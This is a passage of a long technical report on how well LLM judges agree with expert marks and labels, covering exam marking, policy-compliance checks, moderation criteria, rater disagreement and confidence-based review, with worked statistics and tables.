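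Adding more examples brings diminishing returns. On the chemistry questions, the first five produced most of the gain. In one set of runs, Rao and Callison-Burch got 80.0% agreement with five examples and 80.8% with twenty. Training on the labels can achieve more, but what a model learns may not carry over to new questions. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an earlier study by Sonkar and colleagues in which a small model reached 86.8% when trained on most of the chemistry answers, but only 61 to 69% when trained on three of the questions and tested on the fourth.

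### Different rules, identical marks

A rule can reproduce every expert mark and still be the wrong rule. Suppose examiners have marked 40 answers to a calculation question. Twenty-four answers show a method and state the units, and each got 2 marks. The other 16 do neither and got 0. At least five rules fit all 40 marks, but they give different marks to answers that have only a method or only units.

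| Rule | Both | Neither | Method only | Units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks for method | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 marks for units | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 mark for each | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 marks only for both together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 marks for either | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No number of held-out answers can distinguish the five rules if the answers follow the same pattern, because all five rules would score a QWK of 1 on them. Regression has no unique solution here, and a language model revising a rubric would probably choose whichever rule sounded most sensible.

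The useful labels are those for answers that have only one of the two features. If expert marks were free of error, one mark for a method-only answer and one for a units-only answer would be enough to distinguish all five rules. In practice, evaluators would need several of each. They can search the unmarked answers for cases where the candidate rules give different marks, or make such cases by deleting the units from a real answer. Policy-capturing studies avoid much of the problem by inventing cases in which the features vary separately.

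Features that overlap only partly can also mislead. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discusses an example that is easy to adapt to essays. Suppose marks correlate at 0.4 with the number of good points in an essay and not at all with its length, while points and length correlate at 0.707. Regression then gives points a standardised weight of 0.8 and length a weight of −0.57, as if examiners penalised length. Hoffman shows that the negative weight would appear even if the judges had never had information about that feature. A feature's weight therefore helps predict marks but doesn't prove that examiners used the feature.

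### How expert errors become rules

A rule fitted to an expert's marks can be more accurate than the expert, because fitting averages out random slips. Goldberg, in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), found that models fitted to clinicians' diagnostic judgments were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves, even on new cases.

Consistent errors do not average out. Suppose examiners tend to give long answers one mark too many. A regression that includes length will give it a positive weight, and one that omits it will give too much weight to any criteria that long answers meet more often. In a revision loop, the stronger model would treat each undeserved mark as a mistake by the judge, and it might add a rule that rewards "fully developed" answers. The validation step would not catch this, because the same examiners marked the validation answers and copying their bias raises agreement.

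An exam board can at least check written rules and weights for such biases. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of treatment decisions, proposes regressing doctors' judgments on details of invented patients. Some of these details have no bearing on the outcome, so any weight on them is evidence of bias. The board could likewise include length in its regression and then leave it out of the marking formula, provided that length and quality vary separately in the sample. Marked examples in a prompt can pass on the same bias, but they contain no rule or weight to remove, so the board would need to get them marked again.

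## Applying written rules in compliance checks

A judge given the full policy may still judge by common sense instead. It may flag a post because the post seems harmful, or pass a customer-service conversation because it went smoothly. Such verdicts are often right, since most rules match common sense most of the time. To find out whether a judge is using the policy or common sense, evaluators need cases where the two lead to different verdicts.

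### Five steps to a verdict

A judge has to find the relevant clause, interpret it, establish the facts and check for exceptions before reaching a verdict. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence on where this goes wrong. The team generated 318 customer-service dialogues for airlines, insurers and healthcare companies, and replaced some of the simulated agent's instructions with versions that broke the company's guidelines, so they knew which replies were violations. GPT-5 caught 78 to 84% of these, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91 to 95%. The team searched for violations that another LLM judge had missed, so ordinary ones are probably easier to catch.

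The researchers then sorted GPT-5's errors by hand. Of the 256 violations it missed, it had matched 180 (70%) to the wrong guideline. Typically, the reply broke the guideline for the current step but looked like correct behaviour for a different step. Wrong guidelines also made up 57% of the 208 errors on compliant replies, but many of these may be harmless, because the count includes correct verdicts matched to the wrong guideline. In one case, GPT-5 matched a polite goodbye to the guideline on transferring calls instead of the one on ending them, and correctly found no violation.

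GPT-5 made errors by interpreting guidelines both too strictly and too loosely. It sometimes demanded exact wording when the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It also accepted poor substitutes, such as continuing to talk to a customer instead of transferring the call to a person.

A judge can fail to establish the facts because it never sees them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal but break a policy because of something outside the model's context, such as the identity of a document's recipient. Software can also remove a fact before the judge reads the record. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a model that checked a shopping agent's database changes before they took effect. The model rejected one legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character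 950 of a message, but the software had cut every message to 800 characters.

One of the two exceptions that the bank's loan checker missed also involved a problem with the facts. The application ended with a list of covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping to certain financial ratios) from an earlier loan. The model could not determine which loan they applied to, so it did not flag that the new loan had none.

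Judges have trouble with exceptions that appear far from the rule they modify. GPT-5 sometimes penalised an agent for not meeting a requirement that an earlier step in the dialogue had removed. A judge can also handle rules and exceptions correctly and still choose the wrong verdict, as the loan checker did with the exception that the application had already declared.

### One text, three criteria

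*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether LLM judges use the criterion in the prompt. Four models labelled the same texts as safe or unsafe under each of three criteria. Under the appearance criterion, a text is unsafe if offensive or otherwise sensitive language is severe, repeated or dominant. Under the intention criterion, a text is unsafe if its author expresses or encourages harmful behaviour. Under the demonstration criterion, a text is unsafe if it gives practical guidance for such behaviour.

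For example, someone asks an AI model how to kill a person and get away with it. The question is unsafe by intention, but safe by demonstration because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe under both criteria.

The team paired the judge's two verdicts on each text, one under each criterion, and counted a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right. *Same-label pair accuracy* covers the texts whose correct label is the same under both criteria, and *different-label pair accuracy* covers the rest. Suppose two criteria agree on 90 of 100 texts, and a judge applies the first criterion perfectly but also uses it when asked to apply the second. The judge gets 190 of 200 verdicts right, an overall accuracy of 95%. Its same-label pair accuracy is 100%, but its different-label pair accuracy is zero. A judge that flipped a coin for every verdict would average 25% on both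 measures.

The models had the most trouble separating intention from demonstration. The table gives pair accuracy for these two criteria on four public collections of texts.

| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, different label | GPT-5.2, same label | GPT-5.2, different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| X-Sensitive | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
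| OpenAI Moderation | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| ToxicChat | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

A low different-label score does not prove that a judge ignored the criterion. On Civil Comments, 92% of Gemini's intention verdicts were correct, but it found only 25% of the posts that were unsafe by intention. It may have used a narrower definition of harmful intention than the one reflected in the labels. Gemini also got both verdicts right on 72% of the Civil Comments posts whose labels differed between appearance and intention, which it could not have done if it had ignored the criterion.

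Fixed formulas converted GPT-4.1's scores into the reference labels. The model rated each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, support for the behaviour described and step-by-step instructions, without seeing the three criteria. To check the labels, five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 of the texts. Excluding texts without a clear majority, their majority verdict matched the derived label for 82% of texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration.

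If label errors were independent, the intention and demonstration labels would both be right for about 82% of texts (0.84 × 0.98). The models scored far lower on the texts whose two labels differ, so label errors probably explain only part of the gap. They could still explain much of it in a collection where few texts truly have different labels, because one wrong label is enough to put a text in that group.

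Other evidence suggests that judges use the policy text, but unreliably. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on 150 records of AI agents at work. All four changed their verdicts strongly and in the right direction when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts, more for some judges than for others. These results support the more general argument in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control a model's decisions.

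### Judges against the answer "compliant"

The tau2-bench benchmark has AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Each business has a written policy and a database that the agent can change. Im compared judges that were given the policy with judges that were not. Two annotators labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations, deciding separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. Im weighted the agreement figures to represent all 2,160 conversations.

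| Judge | Policy in the prompt | Agreement on policy compliance | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 0.680 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 0.671 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.667 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.666 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.599 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.460 | 0 | 40 |
| Always "compliant" | – | 0.688 | 11 | 0 |

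Neither the judges nor the benchmark's own scoring (0.653) beat a baseline of always answering "compliant". Most of the differences from that baseline are within the margin of error, but GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy was clearly worse. The policy hardly affected the two weaker judges. It made Sol catch all 11 forbidden changes, but Sol also marked 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right as non-compliant.

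The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because each gave a single pass or fail for the whole conversation, and an agent can comply with the policy but still get the task wrong. In the labelled sample of 120 conversations, 83 complied and only 55 were fully correct. A judge with perfect overall verdicts would therefore have matched the compliance labels in 92 conversations, or 77%. Always answering "compliant" would have matched 69%. This mismatch does not justify the 40 wrong fail verdicts.

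The compliance labels are also shaky. The annotators, Im and a colleague, at first agreed on compliance in only 65% of conversations. They then narrowed the criterion so that an agent complied if the final state was allowed, even if it had made and corrected mistakes. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. These figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining 31 disagreements in a meeting.

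The narrower criterion also leaves out rules about procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts "near misses", in which an agent gets the right result but skips a check that the policy requires first. In tasks with the right outcome, a standard agent skipped such a check for 25.4% of its database changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. An annotator who looked only at the final state would probably call most of these compliant.

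### When violations are rare

About 31% of the conversations in Im's sample broke the policy. Violations are often much rarer, and high raw agreement is then very weak evidence that a grader is accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta with 83 violations in 1,000 cases. The table's last column and the kappas are not in the paper but were calculated from its counts.

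| | Judge A | Judge B | Always "compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless rule first. Kappa ranks it last, but still ranks judge B above judge A, even though judge A catches more violations. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not depend on how common violations are. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge to compare models. They argue that a judge shrinks any real difference between two models' violation rates, multiplying it by Youden's J. If the rates differ by 10 points, judge A will report a difference of about 6.1 points and judge B 4.9.

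That makes A better at preserving differences, but A also raises more false alarms, which add noise. Under the limit that Dorner and colleagues derived, either judge could make a set of expert labels as useful as a set at most about 1.22 times as large, so the two judges are almost equally useful for estimating a single violation rate. When the goal is to find individual violations, A catches 16 more but raises 64 more false alarms. Whether catching one more violation is worth four more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed violation does, which agreement statistics don't measure.

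Flags are also less reliable when violations are rare. Here, 32% of Judge A's flags are right. If only 1% of cases were violations and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 5% of its flags would be right.

### Loan files and AI documentation

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* has the same problem with raw agreement. Testing 11 applications against 36 rules took 396 checks, but the bank's records contained only 13 exceptions. If each exception corresponds to one rule, marking everything compliant would have matched the records in about 97% of the checks. The share of exceptions the model detected, 11 of 13, is more informative, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 58% to 96%.

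The model marked 290 checks as compliant (including those where the rule did not apply), 41 as policy exceptions, and 38 as non-compliant. Some of the 79 flags were real problems that reviewers had overlooked, some repeated the same problem under several rules, and some were wrong. An expert examined only selected findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. According to the report, the system tends to over-flag, as the flight-booking judge in *PROBE* did.

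PASTA (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) is a tool that compares an AI system's documentation with laws such as the EU AI Act and scores each possible violation from 0 to 5. Three lawyers scored all 324 pairs in the test, each consisting of one section of documentation and one article of law. PASTA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median and came within one point of it in 94% of pairs. The lawyers agreed only moderately with one another (intraclass correlation of 0.59).

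The 94% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because low scores were common. A tool that gave every pair a 0 would also be within one point whenever the lawyers' median was 0 or 1. PASTA tended to underrate the more serious violations, which matter most. The team had also picked the sections with the highest violation scores from PASTA itself, so the test gives little evidence about problems in sections to which PASTA gave low scores.

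The number of cases can also be a misleading measure of the evidence. PASTA's 324 pairs combine 18 articles with 18 sections from three documents, so one unusual document could affect 108 pairs. The published 95% interval for the correlation, 0.56 to 0.69, is probably too narrow because it matches the usual formula for 324 independent cases.

| Test | Labelled cases | Enough to show | Not enough to show |
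|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 120 conversations, 37 of them non-compliant | The GPT-4.1 judges miss most forbidden changes | Which evaluator is best on policy compliance |
| Loan applications | 13 known exceptions | The model finds real exceptions, including some that people missed | How much reviewers' time false alarms would take |
| PASTA | 324 pairs from three documents | Its scores rank violations roughly as lawyers do | Whether it would find serious violations in other documents |

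### Turning clauses into separate checks

Im suggests converting each policy clause into a condition that software can check against recorded events, and separating out the parts that need interpretation. Suppose a policy forbids refunds above £500 without a manager's approval, unless the customer has suffered serious inconvenience. A program can check the amount and whether the approval came before the refund, but a person or a language model still has to decide what counts as serious inconvenience.

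This would address several of the errors above. If software runs every clause, the judge cannot overlook one clause because the case matches another. Evaluators can measure each condition's error rate separately and trace a wrong verdict to its cause more easily. But Im proposes the method without testing it. The study did include one simple rule, which flags any database change in a task where the benchmark expects none. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed by Im's definition, which counted a change as forbidden only if it was unexpected. On policy compliance as a whole, the rule agreed with the annotators in only 59.5% of conversations.

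In the loan checker, a model first turned the bank's policy into rules with separate fields for preconditions and exceptions. Experts can correct these rules before they are used. Five runs produced 37 different rules, 33 of which appeared every time. This consistency is good, but it does not show that the rules are correct. A language model then applied each rule and could answer "missing information" or "manual review required" instead of guessing. It answered "missing information" 25 times and "manual review required" only twice, so it may have given ordinary verdicts on some rules that needed human judgement.

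Splitting a policy into many checks also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 36 checks wrongly flags 1% of compliant cases, and their errors are independent, about 30% of fully compliant applications will be flagged at least once. Measuring such low error rates takes many labels per clause, and the bank had only 13 known exceptions across all 36 rules. Someone also has to update the conditions whenever the policy changes.

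*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every action passes its own check but the combination breaks the policy. For instance, if refunds may not exceed £500 per customer, three £200 refunds to one customer would each pass a check on single payments but together break the limit. A check on the customer's running total would catch this, but only if someone had thought to write it.

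Even an explicit formula leaves room for interpretation. In the moderation study, a text counted as unsafe by intention if it scored above 3 out of 10 for both harmful themes and the author's support, and its support score was more than 2 points above its score for distance or neutrality. Anyone can see how the formula produces a verdict, but GPT-4.1 still had to score how strongly the author supported the behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoffs. Experts therefore need to label each such condition as well as the final verdict, because wrong scores can still produce the right verdict.

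## When experts disagree

Im's two annotators often disagreed about policy compliance, and experienced examiners can give the same essay different marks. This report has so far mostly treated an expert label as the right answer, but a judge that contradicts one expert may agree with another. How much the contradiction counts against the judge depends on why the experts differ.

### Slips, standards and open questions

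Some disagreements come from slips. An examiner misreads a word, skips a page or enters the wrong mark, and would correct it on a second look. Others come from different standards, as when one examiner always deducts a mark for an irrelevant false statement and another never does. Neither would change the mark on rereading. Still others come from rating indeterminacy, where the rubric allows the same careful examiner to defend more than one rating.

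In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues at Ofqual asked experienced examiners in England why they had given different marks to the same answers. The researchers used these discussions to sort 64 biology answers and 56 English language answers into four categories, though one answer could belong to several.

| Category | What goes wrong | Biology, of 64 | English, of 56 |
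|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | The examiner breaks a marking rule | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | The examiner misreads or overlooks something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | The student's meaning is unclear | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | The mark scheme does not settle what the answer is worth | 15 | 48 |

Slips are procedural or attentional errors in grading. One biology student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", which only blood vessels can do. Examiners scanning for the keyword gave the mark anyway.

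With both kinds of uncertainty, more than one mark can be legitimate. In a genetics answer, nobody could tell whether the student had written a capital F or a small f, which stand for different versions of a gene, and the marks ranged from 0 to 2. Another student listed two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. The mark scheme did not cover this, so some examiners ignored the wrong features and others deducted a mark. Senior examiners could settle the fungi question for good by adding a rule to the scheme, but a rule could not establish which letter the genetics student wrote.

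These answers came from scripts that schools had sent back for a marking review, and the team picked those that examiners had disagreed about. The counts therefore show why difficult answers cause disagreement, but not how common each cause is. Review statistics also come from a selected group of papers, because schools ask for reviews of marks they doubt. The education magazine Tes, in *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reports that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the exam papers they checked after the summer 2025 exams (198,880 of 513,045). At GCSE, the exams that students in England take at about 16, reviewers checked only 2.7% of papers, according to Tes.

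### How closely examiners agree

In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated how often examiners' marks lead to the same grade as the definitive marks. They used 16.4 million marks from exam boards' quality checks in summer 2017, nearly all on seeds. For each question, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the examiner's mark and the definitive one. They then combined these across the whole qualification and compared the result with the distances to the grade boundaries.

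The probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95. Ofqual still cites this research as evidence that marking is generally good. A judge that matched the definitive grade 60% of the time would be far worse than human examiners in the mathematics qualification but slightly better in the English one.

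Rhead and colleagues point out that the boards' systems record only one definitive mark per answer, even when other marks would be legitimate. Counting those marks would raise the 0.52, so it does not mean that 48% of those grades were wrong. The definitive mark itself may also be wrong when most examiners agree on a different one.

Examiners' errors also partly cancel out. In physics, the standard deviation of the gap was typically within 4% of the available marks for a single paper, but within 2% for a whole qualification. Boards usually divide a student's answers among several examiners, so a harsh one affects only some of the marks. If a single judge marked everything, its severity would affect every answer and would not cancel out.

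Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers. The marks varied slightly more than in the exam boards' own data, perhaps partly because no student's grade depended on them. Before the analysis, the team removed 24 of the 173 examiners because the principal examiner had rated their marking as problematic. Of those 24, 21 were marking English, nearly a quarter of all the English examiners. The human baseline therefore comes from examiners selected partly for agreeing with the principal examiner, so an LLM grader that matches it has met a fairly strict test.

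### What a single label leaves out

Evaluators usually reduce several ratings to one label. Suppose five experts score an answer 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 out of 6. The majority vote is 2 and the rounded average is 3. An adjudicator who agrees with the minority would label it 5.

**Majority vote** discards the minority's marks and the size of the split. It is good at removing isolated mistakes. But if three of five experts are always strict and two are always lenient, the label always follows the strict standard, and an LLM judge that shares the lenient standard looks inaccurate.

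Averaging gives the minority some weight but hides how the marks were spread. This answer averages 3 although no expert gave it a 3, and five experts who all gave it a 3 would produce the same average. An error of five marks by one expert also moves the average of five experts by a full mark.

Rounding can also bias the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on essays by English learners. For 46.8% of the essay ratings, the human average fell exactly halfway between two levels and was rounded up to produce the label. This raised the labels by about 0.23 of a level on average, so a judge that matched the unrounded averages perfectly would appear too harsh by that amount.

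**Adjudication** can correct slips because someone looks at the case again. But it replaces the experts' standards with the adjudicator's and discards the evidence that the case was disputed. When two examiners mark the same answer independently, some boards use the senior examiner's mark. Others use the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. If examiners' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of two marks, the higher mark will average about 1.1 marks more than a single examiner's, or a little less because of the limit on the gap. A judge calibrated to these marks would learn to mark higher than a single examiner does on average.

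Evaluators can avoid most of these losses by keeping each expert's original rating alongside the final label. They can then report the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed cases, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. An error on a unanimous case is much stronger evidence against a judge than an error on a three-to-two split.

### Asking for every acceptable rating

Even the original ratings may not show whether experts thought more than one answer was reasonable. If half the experts call a post toxic, both halves may be confident in their answers, or all the experts may think either answer is reasonable and pick one at random. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts *forced choice*, the usual instruction to pick a single rating, with a *response set*, in which the expert selects every rating that could reasonably apply.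 The paper proves that forced choices are enough to work out the response sets only when the options and instructions specify what raters should do if several ratings seem right.

A judge and an expert can agree completely on which labels are acceptable and still make different forced choices. Suppose experts consider 60 of 100 posts clearly safe, 20 clearly toxic and 20 open to either reading. When the experts have to choose, they label all 20 open posts safe. Judge A has the same response set as the experts for every post, but labels the open posts toxic when forced to choose. Judge B rates the open posts as clearly safe and also wrongly labels five of the clearly toxic posts safe.

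| Agreement with the experts, out of 100 posts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 80 | 95 |
| Response set | 100 | 75 |
| Decision to remove any post that could reasonably be toxic | 100 | 75 |

Forced choice makes judge B look better, but a platform that wants to remove every possibly toxic post should use judge A. A platform that removes only clearly toxic posts should also use A, because A identifies all 20 of them and B identifies only 15.

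When experts differ in their response sets, the paper records the share of them who would accept each rating. These shares can add up to more than 100%. It then scores a judge by the mean squared error between its shares and the experts':

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \left(J_{ik} - H_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $H_{ik}$ is the share of experts who would accept rating $k$ for case $i$, and $J_{ik}$ is the corresponding share of repeated judge runs.

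Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model about every case ten times in each format. The models differed greatly in how they handled cases where more than one rating could be correct. When rating the fluency of summaries, a model that had picked the negative rating would also accept the positive one with a probability of about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

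These differences changed which judge looked best. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions about which content to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions. On fluency, choosing a judge by one of the forced-choice measures added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

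The 30% loss is the largest the paper reports, and it depends on an assumption. The existing human ratings were all forced choices, so the team had to simulate the experts' response sets. They assumed that an expert who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one with a probability that was the same for every case in a task, and they tried a range of values taken from the models. If real experts rarely think two ratings are acceptable, the loss would usually be smaller. When the probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, judges selected with the best forced-choice measure were almost as good as those selected with response sets. That measure compares the full distribution of ratings instead of only the most common one.

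The simplest remedy is to remove the indeterminacy by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. If that is impractical, evaluators can collect response sets. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings need both kinds of rating for only a small sample. In the experiments, 100 cases rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

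The method covers only scales with separate options, but exam reviewers in England do something similar with marks. They change a mark only if it is wrong, and leave it if it is one of several legitimate marks. An exam board could test an LLM judge by measuring how many of its marks senior examiners would leave unchanged.

### Essays that five markers could not rank

Experts can disagree so much that their labels contain almost no information about which work is better. Yeadon and colleagues found this with physics essays at Durham, although the same judges had ranked answers to structured physics questions fairly well. The researchers collected 60 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five markers with experience of the course scored every script out of 100.

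The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the reliability of a single marker (the intraclass correlation) was 0.035, so almost none of the variation in marks came from differences between the scripts. Two markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, close to the difference of about 6.9 expected if both had picked marks at random from the same bell curve with the paper's reported standard deviation of 6.1.

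The five models marked the essays with no guidance, then with the course's marking guidance, and finally with the guidance and five graded scripts as examples. The graded scripts ran from near the bottom of the human marks to near the top and were not among the 55 scripts used for testing. The averages and spreads below pool the marks from all five models. The errors and rank correlations compare the models' average mark with the average mark from the five human markers.

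| What the judges had | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays only | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.088 |
| Marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.044 |
| Guidance and graded scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.034 |

The human markers' average was 66.3. When the LLM judges were given graded scripts as examples, their average error fell to less than half the typical gap between two human markers, but they ranked the essays no better than before. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges learned from the examples where marks usually fall, but not how to recognise a better essay.

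The error of 3.2 is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against the average of five markers' marks, which varies much less than a single marker's marks. Based on the spread and reliability of the human marks, giving every script a 66 would have produced an average error of only about 2.3.

The near-zero rank correlations do not prove that the judges were bad at ranking, either. If single markers correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average of $k$ markers is

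$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With five markers and $r = 0.054$, the reliability of their average mark is about 0.22. Even a judge whose marks matched the true quality of every script would correlate with that average at only √0.22, or 0.47. A judge whose marks correlated at 0.5 with true quality would get about 0.24. With 55 scripts, the 95% interval for the models with graded examples runs from −0.22 to 0.28. This includes both 0 and 0.24, so the test cannot distinguish such a judge from one whose marks are unrelated to quality. The true correlation between markers may also be zero, in which case even a perfect judge would have zero correlation with their average.

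More labels of the same kind would help only slowly. By the same formula, each essay would need about 41 markers for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.7. The low reliability may come partly from the essays, not only from the markers. If the essays were all of similar quality, even careful markers would have trouble ranking them consistently. A better test would use essays that differ more in quality, or a marking scheme that tells markers what to look for.

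### Agreeing with examiners more than they agree with each other

A GCSE study found much better agreement between human examiners, and the LLM judges appeared to do better still. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 student answers from mock exams run by Medly AI, a company that sells AI marking and employs the authors. Two examiners independently marked each answer. Each model got the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. About 15% of the answers included handwriting, which the models had to read from an image.

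The table shows QWK averaged over questions, with more weight given to questions worth more marks. The judge's figure is the average of its agreement with each of the two examiners.

| Subject | Best model | Judge with examiner | Examiner with examiner | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
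| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

The English result is based on 899 answers to only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model for each subject using the same answers they report results on, which slightly inflates the differences. And as in Ofqual's studies, no student's grade depended on the marking, so the examiners may have agreed less than they would in a real exam.

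It may seem odd that a judge can agree with two people more than they agree with each other, but this happens whenever its marks contain less random error than theirs. In a simple model, each mark is the answer's true quality plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation that comes from quality. Two examiners with reliability $r_E$ and independent errors correlate at $r_E$. A judge with reliability $r_J$ that measures the same quality correlates with each of them at

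$$\sqrt{r_J\,r_E}$$

If each examiner's reliability is 0.65, two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65. A judge with a reliability of 0.87 correlates with each examiner at √(0.87 × 0.65), or about 0.75. Both correlations match the English results, since QWK equals the correlation when two graders have the same average and spread. Such a judge would be about as reliable as the average of three or four examiners, by the formula for averaging markers. Even a judge with no random error would correlate with a single examiner at only √0.65, or 0.81.

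The GCSE result is plausible, and it is evidence that these LLMs work as a second marker. But the statistical model only shows that a reliability of 0.87 would explain the figures. It assumes that the judge and the examiners measure the same thing and that the examiners' errors are independent, which two marks per answer cannot confirm.

### Biases that examiners share

In this model, a bias that examiners share, such as the preference for long answers discussed earlier, looks the same as quality. Suppose 50% of the variation in each examiner's marks comes from quality, 15% from that preference, and 35% from random error, and that length is unrelated to quality. The examiners still correlate at 0.65, and a judge with the same preference and a reliability of 0.87 still correlates with them at 0.75. A judge that measures quality perfectly and ignores length correlates with them at only √0.50,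 or 0.71, so an evaluator who picked the judge with the higher agreement would pick the biased one.

Examiners sometimes rely on superficial features. One English examiner in Morin and colleagues' study said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." Another described how a typical 5-out-of-8 answer looks before anyone reads it: two and a half sides, in paragraphs, with legible handwriting. Morin and colleagues think such shortcuts are unlikely to affect all examiners in the same way, which would make them mostly random error in the model. Any effect that most examiners share would count as quality in the model.

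Judges may also share biases. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with a cheaper classifier called Jev on work that people had already rated. On all seven test sets that mainly used ordered scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For ratings of whole conversations, the average QWK was 0.61 between judges and 0.35 between judges and labels. Each human rater's agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.29, so here too the judges beat the human baseline.

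Noisy labels or similar strictness among the judges could produce this pattern, but the judges also tended to give the same verdict when they differed from the label. On the cases where Jev was most confident and differed from the label, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. In some of these cases, the label may have been wrong and all the judges right, but the original labels are not enough to determine this. Ratings from more experts would help identify wrong labels, but would not reveal a bias that those experts also share.

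An exam board can test directly for a shared preference for length by padding real answers without adding content. If examiners who have not seen the originals give the padded versions higher marks on average, they are rewarding length.

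## Choosing which verdicts an expert should review

Correcting a judge's severity or its reported violation rate still leaves many individual verdicts wrong, and experts seldom have time to check every verdict. In *selective grading*, the judge gives each verdict a confidence score, the evaluator accepts the verdicts that score above a threshold, and an expert grades the rest. The share of verdicts accepted is the *coverage*. The method helps only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

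### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

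| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 65% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

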